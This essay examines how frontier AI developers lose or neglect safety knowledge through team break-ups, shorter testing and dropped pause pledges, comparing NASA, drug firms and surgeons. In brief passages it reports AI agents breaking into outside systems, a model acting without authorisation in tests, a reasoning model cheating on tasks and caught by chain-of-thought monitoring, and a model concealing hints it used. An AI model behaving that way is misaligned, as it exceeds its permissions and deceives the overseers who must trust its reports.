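OpenAI's main safety teams came out of an earlier reorganisation. Dave Willner, the company's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI stopped looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams. Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Preparedness assessed how dangerous the models were, and Superalignment worked on aligning AI more intelligent than people.

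OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20 percent of its computing power and aimed to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 20 and moved the remaining members into other research groups. It described this as integrating the work more deeply into its research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over as head of alignment research but left for Anthropic that August.

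As he left OpenAI, Leike posted on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", The Verge reported. In a longer passage that Obsolete quotes, he said that building machines smarter than people was inherently dangerous and that OpenAI was shouldering an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in reply that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

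The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. It had advised on whether OpenAI and the wider world were ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI. OpenAI does not appear to have published the team's size. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify where most of the staff would go. Brundage wrote in his farewell message, reproduced by Obsolete, that the economic research team, until recently part of AGI Readiness, would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the company would distribute everyone else among other teams.

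Brundage seems to have tried to hand over his knowledge. He wrote that he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He was also working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team Achiam was building. But Brundage published the message on a Wednesday, and it gave that Friday as his last day on the company's internal chat. He had little time to pass on six years of experience unless the handover had begun well before then.

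Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had broken up the team in recent weeks and transferred its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI confirmed the transfers. The team had lasted about 16 months. If Brundage's projects did move to Mission Alignment, any still running needed another team to take them over after little more than a year.

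Accounts of what Mission Alignment did differ. Platformer says OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a much more technical-sounding company description, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team the successor to Superalignment. Platformer's description fits better with a team of seven that inherited projects from AGI Readiness. If Platformer is right, the end of Mission Alignment mostly affected work on policy and the company's mission, and Superalignment never had a direct successor.

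### The merger of July 2026 and the dispute over Preparedness

In July 2026 OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, according to a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, obtained by Maxwell Zeff of WIRED. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out that Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, now reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Chen's reason was that faster training and releases had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

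Safety staff can move to a new reporting line without losing much knowledge if they keep working together. OpenAI also put its safety staff under Glaese, who came from alignment and so knew the subject. But the reorganisation may have gone further than the memo described. In August Axios relayed a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. The Hugging Face break-in was coming to light at the same time. Investigators of such an incident need to know quickly whom to ask, which is difficult if people's jobs are changing.

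TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's duties to senior staff in existing teams, with biological risk and cyber assigned separately. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. TNW published the denial above its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

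Engadget apologised for the first version of its article *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed Preparedness. OpenAI had hired him from Anthropic in February, so he held the post for about five months. According to TNW, he stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

Both sides therefore accept that biological and cyber risks have separate leads, but they disagree about whether those leads and their staff still form a team. Whether they count as a team matters less than whether the specialists still meet, use the same testing tools and review each other's conclusions. OpenAI has not said whether they do, and press accounts of the dispute don't cover this.

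The arrangement is also less new than the headlines suggested. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was already spread across several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Between its launch in December 2023 and the end of July 2026, Preparedness had a head for only about 20 of 32 months. Scandinaro may have spent his five months reuniting the work, in which case OpenAI lost more in July 2026 than it would have if he had only coordinated people who remained in separate teams.

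In August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability. This is mildly reassuring early evidence that somebody at the company could still make the kind of judgement that Preparedness existed to make. But the staff may have been using tests and thresholds produced under the old arrangement only weeks before, and it will be harder for them to design new ones when they need to.

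### Meta and Microsoft

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023. The Information reported in November that most members were moving to the company's generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the move would bring them closer to product development and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

The team had existed since 2019, but Business Insider had reported that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could implement its ideas. If that is accurate, being a separate team had not given it much influence. Its members may have had more effect in the product group, although they would also have had product deadlines to meet.

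Microsoft, which is not one of the frontier developers considered here, kept its written AI principles but lost a team that knew how to apply them. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that the company had eliminated its ethics and society team. The team had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 had cut it to roughly seven, mostly through transfers. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the principles. Former members of the ethics and society team said that product staff often read the principles without seeing how they applied, and that the team's job had been to show them.

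### Superalignment's research after the team

Superalignment had three main lines of research. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the study of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model without holding it back. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to check work that is too difficult or extensive for them to check unaided. Automated alignment research means building AI that can do alignment research.

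In its main experiment on weak-to-strong generalisation, published in December 2023, the team trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, as an analogy for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The labels contained many mistakes, and the training method encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own confident answers when they differed from the labels. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model but below what it could do with correct labels.

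OpenAI does not appear to have published a direct follow-up to this experiment. At least six of the paper's 12 authors had left the company by the end of August 2024, including both leaders of Superalignment. The method was public, so researchers elsewhere could continue the work, and OpenAI had announced $10 million in grants for outside research on the problems Superalignment was studying. Leike resumed all three lines of research at Anthropic.

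In June 2024, a month after the team ended, OpenAI published scalable oversight research on a model that criticises code written by ChatGPT. People who used it while reviewing code outperformed people without help about 60 percent of the time. Leike was a co-author, so much of the work must date from before the team ended, and its publication is little evidence that the research survived.

A paper from March 2025 is better evidence. OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to read the chain of thought of a more capable reasoning model and catch it cheating on tasks. As in the 2023 experiment, a weaker AI supervised a stronger one, but by monitoring it instead of training it. The paper's co-authors included Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had worked on the 2023 experiment, and Aleksander Mądry, the former head of Preparedness. At least some of the dissolved team's knowledge had therefore carried over to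 a new group and a new problem through people who stayed.

Superalignment's work on automated alignment research is harder to trace. The team planned to build an AI alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it at scale with large amounts of computing power. The team's techniques survived its break-up, and in 2025 OpenAI still wanted safety methods that improve along with its models. However, it does not appear to have given another team the same goal and four-year deadline, which would have fallen in July 2027. No successor team seems to be responsible for saying whether OpenAI is on course.

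### Integration or a separate team

The first argument for integration is that it lets safety staff influence a model earlier. A separate team that sees a model shortly before launch can recommend more safeguards or a delay, but can no longer influence how the company trains it. Chen said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Someone who works alongside the people training a model can question a reward or a data source while it is still easy to change, and also learns things that never reach a formal report.

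TNW notes that central teams can also become places where warnings are filed but not acted on, with the people who write the assessments working far from the people who build the models. Meta's team seems to have had a similar problem. Gizmodo suggests another reason for reorganising, which is that the industry is immature and the points at which a developer needs safety staff may keep changing. It adds that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI used the July merger as an excuse to cut safety procedures.

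Critics of the merger worry that it makes safety staff less independent. Staff who report to the head of research have less power to delay that person's models and may depend on the same person for promotion. They may give in without realising it. After a year of sharing the research team's deadlines, a safety researcher could come to see a two-week delay as a serious setback and a worrying test result as probably noise.

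Another argument for a separate team is that one group can assess a model's risks together. It can compare the model's biological and cyber results, notice if both tests failed to draw out its best performance for the same reason, and apply the same standard of proof to both. A separate team also makes it clear to staff and outsiders whom to hold responsible. If the work is split among leads in different teams, each could reasonably assume that someone else is examining how the risks combine.

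These arguments are partly about different choices. Who safety staff report to mainly affects their independence, while who they work with every day mainly affects what they know as a group. A developer could keep its evaluators together and have them report to the head of research, which would preserve most of their shared knowledge but reduce their power to object. Or it could place them in separate product teams and let an independent committee decide on releases, but the committee would then depend on scattered specialists to tell it about problems.

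A middle course would be to send some safety staff to work with model developers while a core team stays together to maintain the tests and review the results. The Wipro research gives some support for building such links slowly. *Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams* (Huckman and Staats, 2010) found that teams whose members had more varied experience generally performed worse, but that teams whose members knew each other well could use that variety to improve. Mixing safety and capability researchers may therefore help only once they have worked together for a while, and the first model or two after a merger could be the riskiest.

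Committees also need stable membership if they are to keep an overview of a company's safety work. In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, with five senior staff among the members. By April 2025, only two of the five were still in the same or similar roles at the company, according to Obsolete.

Integration would look better if safety staff began raising problems earlier in training, developers changed the models as a result, and fewer known failures reappeared in the next model. The evidence would favour a separate team if one had rightly stopped launches that research leaders wanted, or had found combined risks that specialists spread across different teams missed. Developers could collect most of this evidence from their own launch records, but they publish very little of it.

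TNW proposes a simpler test, which is whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or someone else discovers the problem first. OpenAI did announce the August slowdown. But this test cannot detect cases where OpenAI should have paused and did not, which is the failure that critics of integration fear most.

An outside assessor could check for lost knowledge more directly by asking the people now responsible for biological and cyber risk to explain the thresholds they inherited, including which results their predecessors distrusted. This could be done in a few days. If those staff could answer well, the reorganisation probably did little harm to that part of OpenAI's safety knowledge, though it could still have affected their independence. If they first had to find former colleagues in other departments, the knowledge would still be in the company but might not be available in time for a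 launch decision.

Both designs also need time to work. Superalignment lasted ten months and Mission Alignment 16, and Scandinaro led Preparedness for about five. TNW, citing the Financial Times, reports that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff. A team that expects to last less than a year has little reason to write good documentation or train a successor, so frequent reorganisation could reduce both the knowledge a team builds up and how much of it survives when the team ends.

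## Changed priorities and safety knowledge that goes unused

A developer can keep its safety staff and documents while its managers make decisions without using what those staff have learned. *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (Broekema, 2025) defines organisational forgetting as an unintentional loss, so managers who know a lesson and decide against it have not forgotten it. In practice, it is hard to tell whether managers have forgotten a lesson or decided against it. An organisation may lose a technique, such as a periodic check, or it may keep the technique and lose the reason for it, which Broekema treats as the deeper kind of forgetting. Managers who no longer know why a check takes eight weeks will find it easy to approve shortening it to five.

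In Gan's model, neglecting knowledge is as harmful as losing it for as long as the neglect lasts. But managers can start using neglected knowledge again almost immediately if the people who hold it have not given up and left.

### How a shorter check becomes normal

Suppose a safety team takes eight weeks to test each new model. A rival's launch brings the release date forward, and the team gets five weeks. It drops the tests that rarely find anything and spends less time trying to draw out the model's best performance. The model does no serious harm after release. Managers then plan five weeks for the next model, because five seemed enough last time, and anyone who wants eight has to argue for the extra three. A few models later, most of the team has never run an eight-week test, and the next cut starts from five weeks.

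The managers are wrong to treat the harmless release as strong evidence that the shorter check is adequate. If the shorter check raises the chance of a serious failure from 1 percent to 3 percent per release, a developer's chance of getting through ten releases without one falls from 90 percent to 74 percent. Ten clean releases are likely with either check, so they provide very little evidence about which check is adequate. At one launch every three or four months, collecting even this weak evidence would take about three years.

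The physicist Richard Feynman noticed the same reasoning at NASA when he helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI website by a former spacecraft test engineer, quotes him as saying that officials under schedule pressure altered safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". They also took earlier successful flights as proof that a known fault was harmless. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

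Even at a risk of 1 in 67.5 per mission, the Shuttle had about a 27 percent chance of flying 87 missions in a row without losing a crew, as it did between its two disasters.

### What lapsed at NASA after Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because hot gas leaked past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a booster rocket joint. A presidential commission under William Rogers investigated and recommended changes to both the rocket and NASA's management. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on re-entry after a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch.

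The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) found that three practices from before the Challenger accident had returned by the time of the Columbia accident: staff were not worried enough when equipment behaved unexpectedly, the safety programme was silent, and managers were under pressure to keep to the schedule.

NASA had never fully adopted one of the main lessons, which is different from forgetting it. The Rogers Commission wanted a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. By 2003 the safety organisations supporting the Shuttle got most of their funding from the Shuttle programme, whose decisions they were supposed to question.

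Other lessons did lapse. The Rogers Commission had criticised NASA for making a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe. Engineers who feared that the foam had damaged Columbia met much the same attitude while the shuttle was in orbit. They had to shorten their first briefing on the damage to fit the schedule, and it still took 40 minutes. The senior managers' meeting then spent three minutes on the subject, and its leader hurried towards the conclusion that the flight was safe. The Board suggested that one manager could have changed the discussion by asking for proof that Columbia had not been harmed.

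NASA had come to treat foam strikes as normal, as it had with O-ring damage. The Shuttle's designers had not expected foam to come off and hit the vehicle. After the first strike, engineers concluded that the Shuttle could tolerate the damage, and NASA then took later strikes as evidence that the Shuttle was behaving as predicted. Foam from one part of the fuel tank came off on about 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. When a large piece came off in October 2002, managers gave the event a lower classification than earlier ones. Similarly, NASA had closed the booster joint's entry in its problem-reporting system a month before the Challenger accident.

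Budget and schedule pressures pushed NASA in this direction. The Shuttle budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in about a decade, and NASA responded by cutting staff and outsourcing some work, including safety oversight. NASA had also tied the launch schedule to the construction of the International Space Station, so any flight delay held up the station. The Board held the White House and Congress, which had set these constraints, partly responsible.

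NASA had a database called the Lessons Learned Information System, but senior safety managers did not use it when they made decisions. The Board also found a wealth of other data scattered across databases that nobody could easily combine. Broekema's account of how lessons are passed on helps to explain this. A lesson is least likely to be lost when the same unit learns, stores and applies it. It is most likely to be lost when an outside inquiry draws it, as happened after Challenger, because it must then pass into the organisation, into storage and out again to whoever needs it.

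Accident investigators know the outcome, which makes earlier decisions look worse than they did at the time. The Board tried to allow for this by reconstructing what engineers and managers believed when they made each decision. It also warned that NASA could not solve its problems through resignations, retirements or transfers alone, because an organisation's culture can outlast the people in it. Similarly, if an AI developer replaced the managers who had cut testing time, their successors might do the same.

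### Drug companies after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, built a theory from the two Shuttle accidents and tested it on drug companies. They argue that a serious error leads a company to focus more on safety and less on other aims such as efficiency and innovation. Over time this effect weakens, the other aims regain priority, and another serious error follows.

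Their data cover all the companies that introduced drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States from 1997 to 2004. There were 146 companies, and 48 of them had a serious error in that period, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get FDA approval for a new one, and having to add a boxed warning (a prominent notice of serious risks) to a label.

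After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers used as a sign of attention to innovation. They also tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials, which the researchers used as signs of attention to safety. This caution then declined. The university's summary doesn't give the size of these changes or how quickly they faded, so the decline can't be compared with Lockheed's 4 percent a month.

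Regulators' demands may also explain part of the pattern. A regulator that refuses a drug or adds a warning may ask for more trials, in which case the company would run more of them after an error and fewer once it had answered the regulator's questions, even if it had forgotten nothing. The drop in patent applications is harder to explain this way, although money spent on extra trials can't be spent on inventing new drugs.

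Polidoro, in *Never Again… Until Next Time*, names complacency as the most common cause of forgetting safety lessons, though turnover, reorganisation and new executives can also contribute. A long period without errors makes people feel safe, and cost-cutting resumes. *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that outside pressure falls as the media and the public move on. If Polidoro is right, a developer that kept all its safety researchers would still be at risk of forgetting.

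Polidoro also doubts that a company can focus equally on safety and other goals, and told the university that no data point in the sample supported the idea. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme suggests that the cycle is at least avoidable. The Navy created SUBSAFE in 1963, after the submarine Thresher sank, to check that hulls were sound. According to *Reflections on safety*, no submarine certified under it has been lost since. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, lacked certification because of schedule pressure and weak commitment to the new programme. A clean record also misled NASA, but six decades without a loss are stronger evidence than 87 flights. The Navy also kept training people in the reasons for the rules, which a company may cut to save money when it hasn't had a recent accident.

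### Compute, release cycles and testing time at OpenAI

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. OpenAI has bought far more since, so even if it had kept the promise in full, the team's share of the company's total computing power would have shrunk.

Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to receiving the computing power it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike's complaint that his team had struggled to get computing power supports this. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would confirm or refute the report, or to have explained why it changed the commitment.

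The shortfall may have slowed learning less than the percentages suggest. In Gan's model, a developer that gives safety research 20 percent of its compute learns only 1.5 times as fast as one that gives it 5 percent. The shortfall matters more as evidence of priorities. The company turned down the requests while Leike, the person best placed to say what the research needed, still worked there. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his later resignation.

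In August, Fortune (2024) described OpenAI as shifting towards products and commerce, with less emphasis on research into making AGI safe. The company had recently hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a head of strategic initiatives. Any company growing that fast would need such people, so the hires alone are weak evidence of how it treated safety research.

Two years later, Mark Chen described the time pressure himself in his July 2026 memo on the merger, which PYMNTS quoted. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn", and that the demands on safety were still increasing. Having more work and less time can lead to shorter checks, but Chen did not say that OpenAI had cut any tests. His answer was to involve safety staff earlier. If they test a model throughout its training, shortening the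 final check may lose very little.

Press reports suggest that OpenAI has shortened its safety testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to assess OpenAI's latest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months.

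OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This justifies some of the reduction, because a program can run thousands of known attacks overnight that would take people months. But these attacks are less likely to find a capability that nobody has thought to test for, and the GPT-4 tester's remark suggests that people sometimes need weeks of exploring to find one. The remark is a single recollection about an old model, so it can't show how often this happens.

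Returning to six-month tests would also conflict with OpenAI's current release schedule. At the pace of launches David Robinson oversaw, the company would release one or two newer models before it finished testing the first. It would have to release models less often or use a much larger staff to test several at once.

Developers could make changes in testing time much easier to follow. Under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, described earlier, they would state how long staff had to interpret results before deployment. If every system card gave that figure and the number of days external testers had, outsiders would not have to rely on unnamed sources.

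### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic openly dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a commitment to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

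Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. This could well be correct, because a pause by one company reduces the danger from its own models but not from its rivals', and the company would lose some of its influence over how others behave. Anthropic could make this argument without believing that its safeguards had become adequate or that dangerous models had become less dangerous.

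The weakness in this argument is that every leading developer can make it at the same time. If each continues because the others would, none of them will pause, even if all of them would prefer to. The new condition also weakens the protection when competition is closest, which is when staff are under the most pressure to shorten their checks.

Anthropic knew what it was giving up in February and explained why, so in Broekema's terms it did not forget anything. It could still forget later, because a manager who joins in 2028 will find a policy without the pledge and may never learn what concerns led to the earlier version.

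### Findings that stopped something in 2026

Safety concerns did interrupt work at several developers in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

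OpenAI and Anthropic paused after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the pauses do not show that either company would have paused in response to a warning alone.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of that. The company had planned to release the model publicly in October. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do in internal tests. Shelving a new flagship model is expensive, so the decision is hard to dismiss as a gesture.

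But OpenAI made this decision less than three months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Haunschild and colleagues would expect any company to be unusually careful at such a time, and to spend less effort on innovation. The events of 2026 may therefore mean that OpenAI has permanently changed how it weighs test results, or that it is in the cautious part of a cycle. Its response to a similar result after a year or two without a public failure would show which.

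### Telling a revised lesson from an abandoned one

Developers should drop some lessons. Broekema points out that lessons go out of date and that an organisation can keep only so many in use, so forgetting some can help. A test that every new model passes easily may be worth dropping. But a manager who cuts a useful test under pressure will probably also have a technical reason, and may sincerely believe it.

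Outsiders can start by asking whether the reason for a change concerns the danger or the company's circumstances. If a company says that a test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, it is making a claim about the danger that other researchers can check. If it says that its competitors will not wait, that may be true and important, but it doesn't show that the original lesson was wrong. Anthropic's revision rests on the second kind of reason. OpenAI's case for faster testing rests on the first, if automated tests find what the longer ones found.

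To check this directly, OpenAI could release a model on the short schedule, have a separate team continue testing it for two more months, and publish any serious problems the first team missed. If the extra testing found nothing new in several models, that would support the shorter check, but not conclusively. Even if the short check missed something serious in three models out of ten, there would be a 24 percent chance of seeing no misses in the first four. The extra testing would still be far more informative than waiting to see whether a release ends in disaster, because it can reveal a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone.

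The timing of a change also helps show why a company made it. A company that relaxes a threshold a year before any model is near it has probably reconsidered the threshold itself. If it does so the week a finished model fails, the launch date is the more likely reason. New evidence should sometimes call for longer tests or stricter limits, so if every revision over several years makes releases easier, outsiders should doubt the stated reasons, even when each one sounds sensible.

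Emergencies will sometimes justify a shorter check, and a developer can keep it from becoming permanent by setting an end date when it shortens the check. The next model then gets the full check unless someone makes the case for less testing.

GPT-6.1 Astra could provide a test of this. If OpenAI releases the model or a successor, it could publish the results of the tests that stopped the launch alongside the new results. Passing the same tests would suggest that OpenAI had fixed the problem. If the company has changed the tests or reclassified the failures as acceptable, it will need to explain why, as NASA should have done when it downgraded the foam strike of October 2002.

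## Safety knowledge that moves between developers

Several of the safety leaders who left OpenAI joined its competitors. If their new employers' models are safer as a result, the industry lost less than OpenAI did. How much less depends on which companies hired the leaders and how well their knowledge applies there.

### Where safety leaders went

The public record is fullest for five people:

| Person | Role before leaving | Next employer | Date |
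|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI | Anthropic | May 2024 |
| John Schulman | Head of alignment research, OpenAI | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab | August 2024, then February 2025 |
| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Non-profit sector | October 2024 |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab | Left OpenAI in November 2024 |
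| Dylan Scandinaro | Staff member, Anthropic | OpenAI, as head of Preparedness | February 2026 |

Leike's move is the easiest to trace in later research. He restarted Superalignment's work at Anthropic, and in June 2025 he was the last author of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which described a way to train a model on labels it generates itself. The method is for tasks that people cannot supervise reliably, which was Superalignment's central problem. Collin Burns, a co-author, had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. He was the first author of OpenAI's 2023 experiment on weak supervisors, which Leike also worked on.

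Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months. He and Leike both co-wrote *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested whether models mention in their chain of thought that they used a hint included in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it. This was a useful warning for OpenAI, which Leike and Schulman had left, because OpenAI also monitors its models by reading their chain of thought.

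Obsolete reported that Weng and Schulman both joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. According to *Pathways to AGI*, its founding group included most of the people who had led GPT-4o's post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves. The company's first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune models for their own purposes. Knowing how training changes behaviour is valuable for such a product. But Thinking Machines does not appear to have published safety testing of the kind Weng oversaw at OpenAI, so some of what she knew may have gone unused there.

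Others joined or founded organisations that test or study AI without building leading models. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of its British counterpart. Brundage told colleagues that he expected to have more impact in the non-profit sector, where he could publish freely. He later founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers.

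### Whether safety skill is collecting outside OpenAI

*Pathways to AGI* argues that these moves form a pattern in which people with a background in safety research leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay at OpenAI or return to it. It concludes that safety expertise is becoming concentrated outside the largest developer, and that what Anthropic or Thinking Machines learns will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models.

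Only some of the senior staff who moved between developers had worked on safety. Anthropic began with senior staff who left OpenAI between December 2020 and February 2021 because they disagreed with its approach to safety. They included Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, who had been vice president of safety and policy; and Chris Olah, who studied how models work internally. Leike and Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. In January 2026 three founders of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI together, but all three had worked on training or optimising GPT-4o rather than on a safety team.

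But this evidence comes from a map of about 60 named people, most of them leaders, and about 40 organisations. It cannot show where less senior safety staff, who do much of the testing, went. *Pathways to AGI* also gives no rule for deciding who has a safety background. If people were classed as having one partly because they moved to Anthropic, the pattern is partly circular.

The map also leaves out most of the people OpenAI hired. Obsolete reported that OpenAI's workforce grew by nearly 1,000, to 1,700, in about the same year that it lost most of its AGI safety staff. Some of the new employees presumably worked on safety. Obsolete also checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, and found that only five of the 29 authors who had been at OpenAI were still there. This confirms that most of the early group left OpenAI, but it doesn't show that they went to the same place.

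The best-known figures on movement between developers come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. The ratio for moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. Safety researchers may well have followed the same pattern, but the estimates cover engineers in general and predate the hiring of 2026. More recent reports are vaguer. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) mentions "several" former OpenAI staff who had moved to Anthropic.

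Two moves since then went against the pattern. Scandinaro left Anthropic for one of OpenAI's most important safety jobs, and Weng was reportedly about to rejoin OpenAI in August 2026. Schulman's departure from Anthropic is a smaller exception, since he went to a new venture. These moves don't reverse the losses of 2020 to 2024, but they make a continuing one-way flow look less likely.

The claim is therefore fairly convincing for senior alignment researchers up to 2024 and unproven for everyone else. Settling it would require counting the safety staff who moved in each direction and those whom each developer trained itself or hired from elsewhere.

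### Surgeons who operate at several hospitals

Safety researchers rarely work for two developers at once, so it is hard to separate their own ability from what their colleagues and tools contribute. This is easier to do for heart surgeons, because many operate at several hospitals in the same period. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) measured whether a surgeon's recent practice at one hospital lowered patient death rates for that surgeon's operations there and at the other hospitals.

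Huckman and Pisano found that surgeons' results at a hospital improved significantly as they performed more operations there, while more operations elsewhere brought no significant improvement. If practice had improved only the surgeons' own skill and judgement, the benefit should have appeared at every hospital. They found preliminary evidence that the improvement came from familiarity with a particular hospital's assets, presumably including its staff and equipment.

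The direction of cause is uncertain, because a hospital may send more patients to a surgeon who is already getting good results there. The study also concerns the extra benefit of recent practice, not the basic ability to operate, which surgeons keep when they change hospitals.

*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a breakthrough operation was introduced. Experience with that specific operation improved performance more than experience with related ones, but it transferred less well to other hospitals. Experience at other hospitals also slowed surgeons' learning.

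If the same is true of safety work, the experience that makes an employee most useful to their current employer is the hardest to take elsewhere. An evaluator's knowledge of one company's tests, graders and colleagues is almost no help at a rival. The evaluator does keep a general sense of how models hide abilities, how tests go wrong and how much effort it takes to get a model's best performance.

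The rival's models may also fail differently, so someone who has learned to recognise when one company's model is cheating on a task may miss the signs in a model trained with different data and rewards. This knowledge probably transfers better than a surgeon's familiarity with an operating theatre, since all the leading models are large neural networks trained in broadly similar ways. But no study seems to have measured how well it transfers.

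Frequent moves waste some of a person's experience, even if every employer values it. Schulman at Anthropic and Scandinaro at OpenAI presumably each spent part of their short time there learning who did what.

### What the hiring company learns

Studies of semiconductor engineers show more directly that knowledge can move with people, because patents list the earlier patents they build on. *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) searched for inventors who had patented first in the United States and later in South Korea or Taiwan. It found 78 probable matches by name and kept 28 after checking each career. These engineers filed 72 patents before they moved and 82 afterwards.

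Song and colleagues compared the patents that the engineers cited after moving with similar patents of the same age that they had not cited. The cited patents more often belonged to the engineers' former American employers. The engineers evidently kept building on what they had learned in their old jobs.

Korea and Taiwan caught up quickly in these years. Together they received no American semiconductor patents in 1983 and 653 in 1997, far more than Germany. Interviews suggested that returning engineers played a significant part. The patents of 28 people could directly account for only a small share of that growth, so if the interviews are right, much of the engineers' influence must have come from teaching colleagues and choosing what to work on.

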